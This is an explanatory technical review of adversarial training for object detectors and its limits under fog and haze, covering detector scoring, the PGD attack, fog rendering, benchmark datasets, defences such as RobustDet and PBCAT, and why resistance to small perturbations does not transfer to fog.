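# Adversarial training for object detectors and its limits in fog and haze

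## Object detection, fog and the meanings of "adversarial"

Object detection is the task of locating and classifying the objects in an image. A program that does this, called a detector, takes a photograph or video frame and returns a labelled box for each object it finds, such as a car or a pedestrian. Driver assistance, traffic surveillance and drones all rely on detectors. Practically every detector in use today is a neural network trained on labelled photographs, most of them taken in good weather.

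Two different kinds of image damage can make an object detector fail. An attacker can alter pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes the detector miss an object or report one that is not there. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the detector on images altered this way. Fog and haze, by contrast, occur naturally and are visible, and they reduce contrast smoothly over most of the image, with a stronger effect on more distant objects. Adversarial training does not reliably protect against fog, so researchers have combined it with removing haze from the image, repairing the detector's internal features, or training on foggy images. To understand why, readers need to know what a detector computes, what fog does to a pixel, and what authors mean by "adversarial", which has at least three senses in this literature.

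### What a detector outputs and how researchers score it

For each object it finds, a detector outputs the four coordinates of a rectangular box, a class such as "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The raw list is long and full of weak guesses, so whoever deploys the detector sets a threshold and drops every box that scores below it. An object in fog can therefore be missing from the output even when its box and class are correct, because its score is below the threshold.

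*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the classic detector into a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone turns pixels into features, which are grids of numbers that respond to edges and textures and, deeper in the network, to larger shapes. Engineers usually pre-train the backbone on image classification before they train the whole detector. The neck merges feature maps of different resolutions so that the detector can find both a distant cyclist and a nearby lorry. The head uses the merged maps to predict classes, scores and boxes. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify and refine each region. One-stage detectors such as RetinaNet and the YOLO family predict everything in one pass, which is faster. In either design, the head cannot detect an object if the backbone's features contain no information about it.

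Training adjusts these parts to lower a loss, a number that grows with the detector's errors. The classification loss penalises a wrong or hesitant class. In its plainest form it equals −log p, where p is the probability that the head gives to the true class: about 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The box-regression loss penalises a badly placed box. Many detectors base it on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together. The total is a weighted sum:

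L = L_cls + λ L_box

*TogetherNet* (2022), a detector for foggy scenes, is built on a small YOLO model. It sets λ to 5 and adds the focal loss, which gives less weight to easy background regions so that they do not overwhelm the few regions that contain an object. An attacker can target either the class term, so that the detector labels a pedestrian as background, or the box term, so that the predicted box moves off the pedestrian.

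Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance on one class as a number from 0 to 100. The evaluator sorts all boxes of that class from the whole test set by score, highest first, and checks them in that order. A box is correct if its IoU with a true box reaches a set value, often 0.5, and no higher-scoring box has already been matched to the same object. (Two boxes of equal size have an IoU of 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.) Every other box is a false alarm. After each box, the evaluator computes the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and the recall, which is the share of true objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose the test images contain four cars and the detector returns five boxes which, in order of score, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when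 the detector finds each of the first two cars and 3/4 when it finds the third. It misses the fourth car, which contributes 0. AP is then (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69 on the scale of 0 to 100.

AP50 is this score at an IoU of 0.5, and mAP is the mean over classes. The protocol of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives a lower number for the same detector. Papers use "mAP" for both, so their mAP figures may not be comparable. For example, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) follows each dataset's convention, reporting AP50 on the older PASCAL VOC photographs but the stricter average on COCO and the street scenes of Cityscapes.

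AP also does not measure how many objects a detector misses at the threshold its operator has chosen, because it sums over all thresholds. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) make this criticism of most of the bad-weather literature in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. In their test, the detector missed 25% of the objects in fog at a single threshold meant to keep misses within 20%.

### Perturbations within a budget

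An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of pixel changes, δ, that someone adds to an image x to make a model fail. A budget, epsilon (ε), keeps the perturbation inconspicuous by limiting how far each pixel value can move in either direction. Papers give ε in multiples of 1/255 because ordinary images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A common choice is 8/255, about 3% of the range.

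The usual way to find a harmful δ within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from zero or from random noise and repeats one update, typically ten times or more:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε )

Here y stands for the true boxes and classes, and L is the detector's own training loss. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L shows which direction of change would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, moves each value a small step α in that direction, and clips any change that exceeds the budget. It also keeps pixel values within the valid brightness range. Despite the "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values, and tiny changes to all of them, each in the direction that raises the loss, add up inside the network to a large change in the output. Adversarial training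 runs this search during learning and updates the network's weights to lower the loss that PGD raises.

PGD needs access to the model to compute the gradient. A fair test of a defended system therefore uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and computes the gradient through every part of it, including any step that cleans the image before detection.

### Fog as a formula

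Fog droplets do two things to the light between an object and a camera. They scatter part of the object's own light out of the way, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the lens. The atmospheric scattering model, which many papers call Koschmieder's law, adds the two effects at each pixel:

I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = exp(−β d)

J is the brightness of the clear scene, I is the brightness in the foggy image, and A is the atmospheric light, roughly the colour of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance d, at a rate set by the fog density β. *Benchmarking Single Image Dehazing and Beyond* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2017) and *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) both build their datasets on this formula.

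Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility, the greatest distance at which t is at least 0.05. Sakaridis and colleagues calculate that this distance is 2.996/β in uniform fog. Fog by definition reduces visibility to below one kilometre, so β must be at least about 0.003 per metre.

For example, a dark car with brightness J = 0.2 might be 100 metres from the camera, in fog with brightness A = 0.9 and β = 0.02 per metre, which means a visibility of about 150 metres. Then t = exp(−2) = 0.135, so about 13.5% of the car's light reaches the camera. The camera records I = 0.2 × 0.135 + 0.9 × 0.865 = 0.805. The fog has changed the pixel by 0.605, or about 154 of the 255 brightness steps, which is about 19 times a perturbation budget of 8 steps.

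The same fog changes the pixels of an equally dark car 10 metres away by only 32 steps, and it doesn't change a pixel that is already as bright as the fog. Fog also shrinks the differences between pixels, which matters more to a detector. If the car has a lighter panel with J = 0.5, the panel and the body differ by 76 steps in clear air. At 100 metres in the fog they differ by only 10, because the formula multiplies the brightness of every pixel at a given distance by t and then adds the same amount to each.

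### Three uses of one word

Researchers in this field call bad weather "adverse" conditions, which is easy to confuse with "adversarial", although no opponent controls the weather. "Adversarial" also refers to several procedures that have little in common.

Here, "adversarial training" without a qualifier means only training against perturbations, the sense used in the security literature. The opponent is PGD or a similar attack that alters pixels, and the goal is a detector that stays accurate when someone tampers with the image.

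Domain-adversarial training adapts a detector to fog when engineers have many labelled clear images and perhaps some unlabelled foggy ones. They attach a small network, a domain classifier, which learns to tell from the detector's features whether a picture is clear or foggy. The classifier's gradient reaches the backbone with its sign reversed, so the backbone learns features that make the classifier fail. Once the classifier can only guess, the features carry little information about the weather, and a detection head trained on clear labels may work in fog. Taylor and colleagues describe an influential example, DA Faster R-CNN from 2018, which aligns features both for the whole image and for individual objects. This procedure involves no attacker and changes no pixels, and it does not train the detector to resist PGD. *TogetherNet* nevertheless calls this kind of alignment "adversarial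 training", and a search for that phrase together with "fog" will return many papers that use the method. The idea of training two networks against each other comes from generative adversarial networks, image generators that some groups use to add fog to clear photographs.

A perturbation can also help the detector. A dehazing network, which estimates the clear image from a hazy one, normally learns to reproduce the clear photograph, but the photograph that looks best to a person is not necessarily the best one for a detector. Reversing the sign of the PGD step makes tiny changes to the clear photograph that lower the detection loss instead of raising it. The dehazing network then learns to output this altered photograph rather than the original. This technique uses an attack method to make better training targets, but it does not defend the detector against attacks.

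### How researchers draw fog

Li and colleagues point out that it is generally impossible to photograph the same scene with and without haze while everything else stays the same, because cars move and the light changes. Most foggy images in this field are therefore computed. Researchers take a clear photograph as J, find the distance of every pixel, choose β and A, and apply the formula. The objects have not moved, so the original labels still apply, and each foggy picture comes with a clear version of the same scene. Researchers also know exactly how thick the fog is. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) renders fog at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres because real foggy datasets typically lack visibility labels.

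The hard part of simulating fog is getting the distances right. Sakaridis and colleagues began with the stereo pairs of Cityscapes, whose depth maps contain errors and large holes. Their program cuts each image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fits a flat plane to the depth values in every patch that has enough of them. The remaining patches take the plane of a similarly coloured neighbour. The program then computes the transmission t from the completed depth map, smooths it along the edges of the photograph and blends in the fog. Li and colleagues report average depth errors of around half a metre in indoor datasets but at least 7 metres in KITTI, a set of driving scenes. At β = 0.02, an error of 7 metres changes the transmission by about 13 to 15%.

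Even with perfect depth, the result is limited because the model assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that the atmospheric light is constant across the image. Sakaridis and colleagues note that constant light is generally a valid assumption only by day. At night, street lamps and headlights break it. Hard shadows in a sunny photograph also remain under the computed fog, though real fog would remove them. When the group kept only scenes with an overcast sky and a correctly identified fog colour, 550 of 3,475 finely labelled images remained.

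Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, identify two more faults in established renderings. Those that take depth from a laser scanner often leave distant regions entirely clear because they are beyond the scanner's range, and many renderings tint the fog blue or green. Mohamed and Huang's program estimates depth from the photograph, treats the far distance and the sky as beyond visibility, and keeps the fog neutral in colour, based on more than 2,000 real foggy images. In 440 pairwise comparisons, viewers preferred its pictures to those of an established method 93% of the time, though the pictures that look right to people may not be the ones that best train a detector. Other groups vary the fog's density with random noise to imitate drifting banks, or solve fuller equations of light transport, which takes much more computation. No rendering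 changes what is in the scene, and Mohamed and Huang note that streets in real fog have fewer vehicles and pedestrians than the clear-weather photographs to which synthetic fog is added.

The synthetic fog in VOC-FOG, the dataset that *TogetherNet* introduced, is cruder. Its photographs have no depth maps, so a formula replaces measured distance: d = √(longer side of the image) − 0.04 × (distance from the image centre), both in pixels. In an image of 500 by 375 pixels with β = 0.1, the transmission is 0.11 in the middle and 0.37 in the corners, whatever the picture shows. *TogetherNet* justifies this by arguing that the centre of a natural photograph usually shows the deepest part of the scene. That is reasonable for a road running to the horizon, but not for a cyclist who fills the frame. The atmospheric light is also only 0.5, a mid-grey, so this fog darkens white surfaces. A model can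 do very well on such images by learning a pattern that no real fog has.

### The test sets

Eight image collections supply most of the evidence on detectors in fog and related image damage. Kenk and Hassaballah (2020) gathered real bad-weather photographs from the web for *DAWN*, as did Li and colleagues for RTTS. For *HazyDet*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) flew drones in fog and added a much larger set of synthetic images, drawing β and A at random for each image from bell-shaped distributions around 0.045 and 0.8.

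| Test set | Images | Fog | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTTS | 4,322 | real | 5: person, bicycle, car, bus, motorbike |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 20,550, from clear street scenes | synthetic, from stereo depth | 8: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle |
| Foggy Driving | 101, of which 33 finely labelled | real | the same 8 |
| DAWN | 1,000 | real; also rain, snow and sand | 6: car, bus, truck, motorcycle, bicycle, person |
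| VOC-FOG | 9,578 for training, 2,129 for testing | synthetic, without true depth | the same 5 as RTTS |
| HazyDet | 11,000 synthetic, 600 real | both, seen from drones | 3: car, truck, bus |
| COCO-C | 5,000, each in 75 damaged versions | synthetic; fog is one of 15 corruptions | 80 |
| COCO-O, weather part | 961 | real; rain, snow and fog together | 80 |

The count for Foggy Cityscapes consists of 20,000 coarsely labelled images and 550 selected for their overcast skies. Detection papers mostly use the finely labelled scenes instead, which *From Fog to Failure* (2025) splits into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Sakaridis and colleagues rendered the fog at five densities, from β = 0.005 (visibility 600 metres) to 0.06 (50 metres), so a score on this dataset means little unless the density is reported with it.

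Michaelis and colleagues made COCO-C by applying 15 corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for image classification, at five severities each. They report a detector's mean AP over all 75 combinations, and that mean as a percentage of its AP on the undamaged images. Fog is a small share of either figure, alongside noise, blur and compression. It is also simulated as a random cloudy texture over the whole picture, equally thick on near and far objects. The weather part of COCO-O has real photographs containing 4,509 objects, but combines the results for fog, rain and snow.

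The main weakness of the real sets is their small size. *TogetherNet* counts nine motorcycles in the 101 images of Foggy Driving, so finding one more can move an mAP over five classes by about two points. Sakaridis and colleagues evaluate detection only on the 33 finely labelled images, because a good detector would lose points for finding objects that the coarse labels leave out. *TogetherNet* reports on all 101 images and on five of the eight classes, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Cars make up 82% of DAWN, and its motorcycles and bicycles have about 107 boxes between them across four kinds of weather. Taylor and colleagues count 1,027 images in the released version and find no official training and test split, so each group has to make its own.

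RTTS is more reliable, with 41,203 labelled boxes. Li and colleagues marked 11,606 of these as difficult and left them out of their scores. The rest include 18,413 cars but only 534 bicycles, although the two classes count equally in the mean. HazyDet has about 383,000 objects, but fewer than 20,000 are in real fog. Most of the objects are tiny. In the synthetic training set, about 63% cover less than a thousandth of the image, so a low score on HazyDet may be due as much to the drone's altitude as to the haze.

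## How adversarial training works on a detector, and what it costs on clean images

Adversarial training leaves the detector's architecture alone and changes the images it learns from. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss low on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss low on the worst version of every image that the perturbation budget allows:

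min over θ of E [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here f_θ is the detector with weights θ, x is a training image, y is its true boxes and classes, and E is the average over the training set. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation δ that raises the loss the most while the weights are fixed. The defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this raised loss low. Security researchers first used the formula for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) adapts it to detectors by using the detection loss, which adds a classification term and a box term for every object in the image.

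Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for an image with millions of pixel values, so PGD approximates it. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Load a small batch of labelled images.
2. Run PGD on them without touching the weights, each time tracing the gradient of the detection loss back through the head, neck and backbone to the pixels.
3. Run the detector on the final perturbed images and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

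The labels stay the same because a change of a few brightness steps doesn't move an object or turn it into a different one. But the perturbations work only against the weights used to find them, so the next batch needs a new search. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes eleven passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Much of the research on detectors tries to reduce the computation the search needs or to choose which loss it should raise.

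### Class gradients against box gradients

An attacker can raise a detector's classification loss and its box loss, but the same change to a pixel can raise one and lower the other. Suppose brightening a pixel by one step raises the classification loss by 3 and lowers the box loss by 2. The total loss rises by 1, so PGD on the total loss brightens the pixel. The perturbation then makes the object harder to classify but easier to locate, so training exposes the detector less to attacks on its boxes.

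Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, measured this conflict on SSD, an early one-stage detector. They compared the gradients of the classification and box losses pixel by pixel and found that they differed in size and did not always agree in direction. They also attacked a single photograph from many random starting points, raising only the classification loss in some runs (a class attack) and only the box loss in others (a box attack). The two sets of perturbed images overlapped only partly. Each attack also damaged the other task, because both tasks use features from the same backbone.

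MTD (for "multi-task domain") attacks each image in two separate ways. From a random start, it takes one large step that raises only the classification loss and, separately, one that raises only the box loss. It then computes the total loss for both perturbed images and trains on the one with the higher loss. On PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8/255, the undefended SSD detector had an AP50 of 72.1 on clean images and 1.5 under a class attack. Adversarial training on the total loss gave 38.7 on clean images and 18.3 under attack, while MTD gave 48.0 and 29.1.

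Class-wise adversarial training (CWAT), which Chen, Kung and Chen introduced in 2021, addresses a different imbalance, the one between object classes. In a street scene with fifteen cars and one bicycle, the cars supply most of the terms in the loss, so PGD mostly attacks the cars and the detector learns little about resisting attacks on bicycles. CWAT weights each object's loss terms according to how many objects of its class are in the image, which spreads the attack more evenly over the classes.

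Later tests give little support to either refinement. Li, Chen and Hu trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC with MTD, with CWAT and with the plain total loss, then ran a stronger class attack on all three. The detectors scored 18.2, 19.1 and 19.0, and their scores on clean images were also within two points of each other. The plain loss may have done so badly in 2019 because Zhang and Wang trained from random weights, whereas Li, Chen and Hu began with detectors already trained on clean images. The gradients may well conflict, but the conflict seems to do very little harm when training starts from such a detector.

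### RobustDet and feature alignment

MTD lost 24 points of clean AP50, and the next methods were designed to recover some of that loss. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, argued that clean and attacked images interfere with each other during training. They took an adversarially trained SSD, trained it a little further on a batch of clean images, and measured how the loss changed on other images. The loss fell on most other clean images but rose on most attacked ones. Further training on attacked images raised the loss on clean images by a larger amount. In the first few layers of the network, some of the weight updates for clean and attacked images pointed in opposite directions.

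Their detector, RobustDet, therefore processes clean and attacked images with different filters. A filter, or convolution kernel, is a small grid of weights that a layer slides across the image. An ordinary layer has one fixed set of filters. A RobustDet layer stores M sets, θ_1 to θ_M, and blends them afresh for each image:

θ = π_1 θ_1 + π_2 θ_2 + … + π_M θ_M

A separate small network, the image discriminator, first processes the image and outputs the proportions π, which add up to 1. It trains on groups of three images: an anchor, another image of the same kind (both clean or both attacked), and one of the opposite kind. The loss penalises the discriminator unless the anchor's proportions are closer, by a set margin, to those of the same-kind image than to those of the opposite-kind image. Without this loss, RobustDet's score under a class attack fell from 41.5 to 37.3.

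An optional second part, feature reconstruction, works in the middle of the backbone. For each image, the network predicts the mean and spread of a distribution of features, draws a sample from it, and passes the sample to a generator trained to reconstruct the clean image, even when the input is the attacked version. This pushes the features of the two versions closer together. At test time, the detector uses the mean.

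In the reported results, RobustDet seemed to avoid the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On PASCAL VOC at a budget of 8/255, it scored 75.4 on clean images, only 2.1 points below the undefended SSD, and 41.5 under a class attack. Adding feature reconstruction lowered the clean score to 74.8 and raised the score under attack to 45.9. On COCO, reconstruction slightly lowered both scores, which Dong and colleagues attributed to the backbone's limited capacity for learning 80 classes.

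Two years earlier, Xu, Huang and Pan (2020), in *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, had pulled clean and attacked features together more directly. They average the backbone's last feature map into one vector per image and add two terms to the training loss. Each term is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two vectors, so it is zero when they point the same way. The first term compares the attacked image's vector with the one that a teacher detector, trained only on clean images, extracts from the clean version. The second compares it with the one that the detector being trained extracts from the clean version. The detection loss weights clean and attacked images equally, and the attack budget in training is small, at 0.01 of the brightness range, or about 2.6/255.

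With three PGD steps in training, the two terms together raised YOLOv3's clean AP50 on PASCAL VOC from 60.4 to 67.7 and its score under attack from 20.1 to 24.1. Faster R-CNN stayed at about 82 on clean images and rose from 13.7 to 26.0 under attack. On COCO, YOLOv3 scored 54.5 after ordinary training, 49.0 after plain adversarial training and 51.0 with feature alignment. All the training methods were tested against the same attacks, so the comparison between them is fair, but the attacks were mild. The score under attack is a mean over attacks of one, three, five and ten steps. An attack with k steps changed each pixel by 1/k of the budget per step, so it reached the full budget only where the gradient kept the same sign at every step.

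### What a smaller step size revealed

RobustDet's measured robustness depended on the size of the attacker's step. Li, Chen and Hu observed that earlier groups had tested their detectors with PGD steps as large as the whole budget. With a budget of 8 and a step of 8, an attack that starts with no perturbation can change each pixel value only by −8, 0 or +8, which makes the search very coarse. Li, Chen and Hu tried steps of a tenth, a quarter, a half and the whole of the budget, and found that a quarter did the most damage. They then ran 20 steps of that size against each defence and computed the gradient through the complete detector.

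Li, Chen and Hu retested RobustDet with the code and trained weights that Dong and colleagues had released. They kept the same attack budget of 8 and changed only the step size. RobustDet's AP50 fell to 0.7 under a class attack, compared with the 41.5 that Dong and colleagues had reported, and to 3.9 under a box attack. The undefended SSD scored slightly higher in the same tests, at 1.3 and 5.3.

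They traced the failure to the image discriminator, which recognised an attack only when the perturbation was large. It missed attacks made through a series of small updates, and the network presumably kept using the filters it had learned for clean images. RobustDet kept nearly all of its clean accuracy but had not become robust, so its excellent clean score does not show that a detector can have both robustness and clean accuracy. Any score it achieves in bad weather likewise comes from a detector that does not resist PGD.

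The stronger attack did much less harm to MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training, which have no discriminator to fool. On SSD, these three methods still scored between 19.6 and 21.0 AP50 under a class attack. Li, Chen and Hu did not test the feature-alignment method.

### Starting from a backbone that already resists attacks

None of these methods starts from a backbone that already resists attacks. They apply adversarial training only to the detection data, in most cases after ordinary pre-training on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu pointed out that a backbone pre-trained this way is itself easy to fool, and that adversarial training needs more data than detection sets have. The usual PASCAL VOC training set has 16,551 images, while ImageNet, the standard dataset for pre-training classifiers, has more than a million.

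Li, Chen and Hu first load a backbone that has already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. Other groups have published such backbones, including the ResNet-50 they used. They then train the whole detector adversarially on the detection data. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, is a tenth as high for the backbone as for the neck and head. This difference lets the new parts learn quickly without overwriting the backbone's resistance. The detector's structure does not change.

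The recipe speeds up the second step with a method called FreeAT. One backward pass can compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights. Ordinary PGD training uses only the pixel gradient until its last pass, while FreeAT uses both on every pass to update the perturbation and the weights together. It repeats this four times on each batch and carries the perturbation over to the next. It also makes a quarter as many passes through the dataset, so it needs about as much computation as non-adversarial training. Training with ten-step PGD took ten times as long and gave similar results, scoring 68.9 on clean images and 32.4 under a class attack, compared with 69.7 and 32.2 for FreeAT.

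In an ablation, Li, Chen and Hu changed the parts of the recipe one at a time to measure how much each contributes. All rows are for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on PASCAL VOC, at a budget of 8/255. SGD and AdamW are two standard rules for turning gradients into weight updates.

| Backbone at the start of adversarial training | Update rule | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | AP50 under class attack |
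|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on clean ImageNet images | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Then also trained on clean VOC images, as part of a detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
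| Adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Changing only the backbone added ten points under attack and six on clean images. With AdamW, lowering the backbone's learning rate to a tenth added even more, 11 points under attack and more than 15 on clean images. At the full rate, the detector lost most of the gain from the better backbone and did worse than with a frozen one. A rate of one fifth was already too high, with scores of 63.4 and 28.5. When Li, Chen and Hu gave a detector with an ordinary backbone ten times as much adversarial training, its robustness levelled off far below that of the new recipe.

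The rest of the detector has much less influence than the backbone. On COCO, Li, Chen and Hu compared Faster R-CNN with FCOS, a one-stage detector, and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer to predict a set of boxes directly. With the same backbone, all three scored between 25 and 28 AP50 under a class attack. Scores rose to about 32 when they replaced ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone of similar size that had also done better against attacks on ImageNet. Using a transformer does not by itself protect a detector. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) found undefended DETR models highly vulnerable to standard attacks on COCO and on the driving scenes of KITTI.

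Li, Chen and Hu suggest that small disturbances grow as they pass from layer to layer, so a network has to suppress them early. To test this, they adversarially trained only half the layers of an image classifier. It classified 38.6% of attacked images correctly when those were the early layers, compared with 9.9% when they were the late ones. Because the experiment used a classifier, it supports the explanation for detectors only indirectly.

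### What clean images lose

Even the best of these recipes makes a detector noticeably less accurate on clean images. Faster R-CNN scores 80.4 AP50 on clean PASCAL VOC images after standard training, 58.5 after the older form of adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, and 69.7 with the recipe of Li, Chen and Hu. The better backbone thus recovers about half of the loss, but the detector still scores almost 11 points lower than it does after standard training.

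Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on COCO, which is a harder dataset, even though perturbations are limited to only 4/255. The AP50 of Faster R-CNN on clean images drops from 62.2 to 49.3 with the new recipe and to 41.2 with the older one. Under a class attack, the detector trained with the new recipe has an AP50 of 25.5, about half its score on clean images, while the undefended detector scores 0.1. The attacks mostly make the detector miss objects or report objects where there is only background.

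Training settings affect how much clean accuracy is lost. FreeAT normally repeats each batch four times. With two repeats, Faster R-CNN kept 75.7 AP50 on clean PASCAL VOC images but only 25.7 under attack, and with six it fell to 64.7 on clean images without becoming any more robust. A smaller attack budget also helps. Xu and colleagues chose theirs after finding that a larger one, combined with one-step attacks in training, hurt both clean accuracy and robustness. Using ConvNeXt-T as the backbone raised the clean score on COCO to 55.4, but an undefended detector with that backbone would probably score higher too, so the gap between the two may be as wide as before.

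The loss is greatest for small objects. The table below gives Li, Chen and Hu's COCO results by object size, using COCO's stricter average AP instead of AP50. COCO counts an object as small if it covers fewer than 32 × 32 pixels and large if it covers more than 96 × 96.

| Detector and training | Small, clean | Large, clean | Small, under class attack | Large, under class attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
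| Faster R-CNN, standard | 24.3 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial | 15.0 | 40.7 | 5.6 | 22.2 |
| FCOS, standard | 26.4 | 54.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| FCOS, adversarial | 16.4 | 40.8 | 6.4 | 22.4 |
| DN-DETR, standard | 19.4 | 62.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DN-DETR, adversarial | 12.5 | 49.6 | 5.3 | 26.7 |

All three detectors lose 36% to 38% of their clean AP on small objects, compared with 20% to 25% on large ones. Under attack, they miss nearly all small objects. Zhang and Wang listed images with small objects among the failures of MTD in 2019. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, still count defences designed for small objects among the main gaps in the field.

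Small objects in road images are mostly distant ones, since a car twice as far away covers a quarter of the pixels. Transmission also falls with distance, so fog reduces contrast most for the objects on which adversarial training has already reduced accuracy most. All three detectors show the same pattern, though the exact percentages may not apply to road scenes because COCO is not a traffic dataset.

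Adversarial training may also lower a detector's confidence scores, and boxes that score below the operator's threshold are discarded. Dong and colleagues found that, among boxes scoring above 0.3 on clean images, MTD's scores were typically around 0.7. RobustDet's were around 0.95, but RobustDet was as easy to fool as an undefended detector. If fog lowers scores further, a detector that starts at 0.7 will lose boxes after a smaller drop than one that starts at 0.95.

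### Patches, textures and the missing YOLO backbones

To perturb every pixel, an attacker needs access to the digital image. Someone standing in front of a camera doesn't have that access but can wear a printed patch, which covers a small area and can change it as much as the printer allows. A more recent variant, the adversarial texture, covers a whole outfit. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the backbone recipe to these physical attacks.

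PBCAT places a square patch at a random position in about half of the true boxes. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to find the box from the patch. The method divides each patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where a change affects the loss most. It allows changes of up to 64/255 within those squares and also perturbs the whole image by up to 4/255. FreeAT and an adversarially pre-trained ResNet-50 limit the added training time. Training Faster R-CNN on COCO took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for the original recipe.

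Li, Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on people, using attacks with full access to each defended model. The scores are AP50 for Faster R-CNN.

| Training | Clean photographs | Printed patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Recipe of Li, Chen and Hu | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Ten defences of other kinds, most of which try to find and erase the patch or filter out its effect on the features, scored 6.0 or less against either type of clothing. PBCAT never saw clothing textures in training, so it generalised to an unfamiliar attack. The faint perturbation over the whole image was essential, as training on patches alone gave only 1.6 against AdvTexture. The transfer also depends on the detector. With DN-DETR, PBCAT scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture,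 and the original recipe gave practically no protection from either.

Adversarial training lowers the score on clean images by less than one point here, but finding people in these photographs is an easy, single-class task on which the standard detector already scores 96.2. The 13 points that Faster R-CNN lost across COCO's 80 classes are a better indication of what a general detector would lose.

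Larger patches made the training less effective. Doubling the side of the patch, so that it covered about 64% of a square box instead of 16%, cut the score against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6 and the score against the printed patch from 78.3 to 63.4, with 16 squares per patch in both versions. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that strong changes over so much of the object destroy the information the detector needs to learn from. Fog also makes large changes over whole objects, so simply allowing larger changes during training may backfire there too.

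The PBCAT experiments do not include YOLO detectors. Li, Zhu and colleagues explain that adversarial training of a detector succeeds only with an adversarially pre-trained backbone, and that nobody had published one for current YOLO models, which use custom backbones. Making one requires adversarial training on all of ImageNet, which Li, Chen and Hu estimate takes three to four times the resources of ordinary pre-training.

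This makes it harder to combine robustness with good performance in fog, because *TogetherNet* and many other fast detectors belong to the YOLO family. Zhang and Wang trained YOLOv3 adversarially without such a backbone, as did Xu and colleagues, but the ablation on Faster R-CNN suggests that YOLO models would score higher with one. Without adversarial pre-training, Faster R-CNN scored 11 points lower on clean images and 13 points lower under attack.

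## Why resistance to small perturbations does not carry over to fog

Adversarial training covers only changes within the budget, and fog exceeds that budget even at short distances. In the worked example, fog brightened a dark car 100 metres away by about 154 steps, compared with a common budget of 8. The training objective doesn't cover such an image, so success against every perturbation of up to 8 steps is no evidence of how the detector will handle it. By the same formula, the fog changes a car this dark by more than 8 steps once the car is about 2.3 metres from the camera. In the thinnest fog that meets the definition, which has a density of 0.003 per metre, that distance is about 15 metres.

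Fog changes an image far more than the perturbation budget allows, but this difference in size does not fully explain why resistance fails to carry over. Classifiers trained on tiny perturbations get better at recognising very noisy images, even though heavy noise is also far outside the budget. Unlike noise, fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background.

### A contrast smaller than the budget

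Suppose that in clear air a plain dark car is 51 steps darker than the road around it, a fifth of the brightness range. At 100 metres in the same fog, 13.5% of that difference remains, or about 7 steps. An attacker with a budget of 4 can brighten the car by 4 steps and darken the road by 4, which closes a gap of up to 8 steps and makes the outline disappear. With a budget of 8, the attacker can do this by changing the car alone, or can make the car lighter than the road. In clear air, a budget of 8 closes at most 16 of the 51 steps. In this fog, the same budget is enough to erase the car's contrast beyond about 58 metres, and a budget of 4 is enough beyond about 93 metres.

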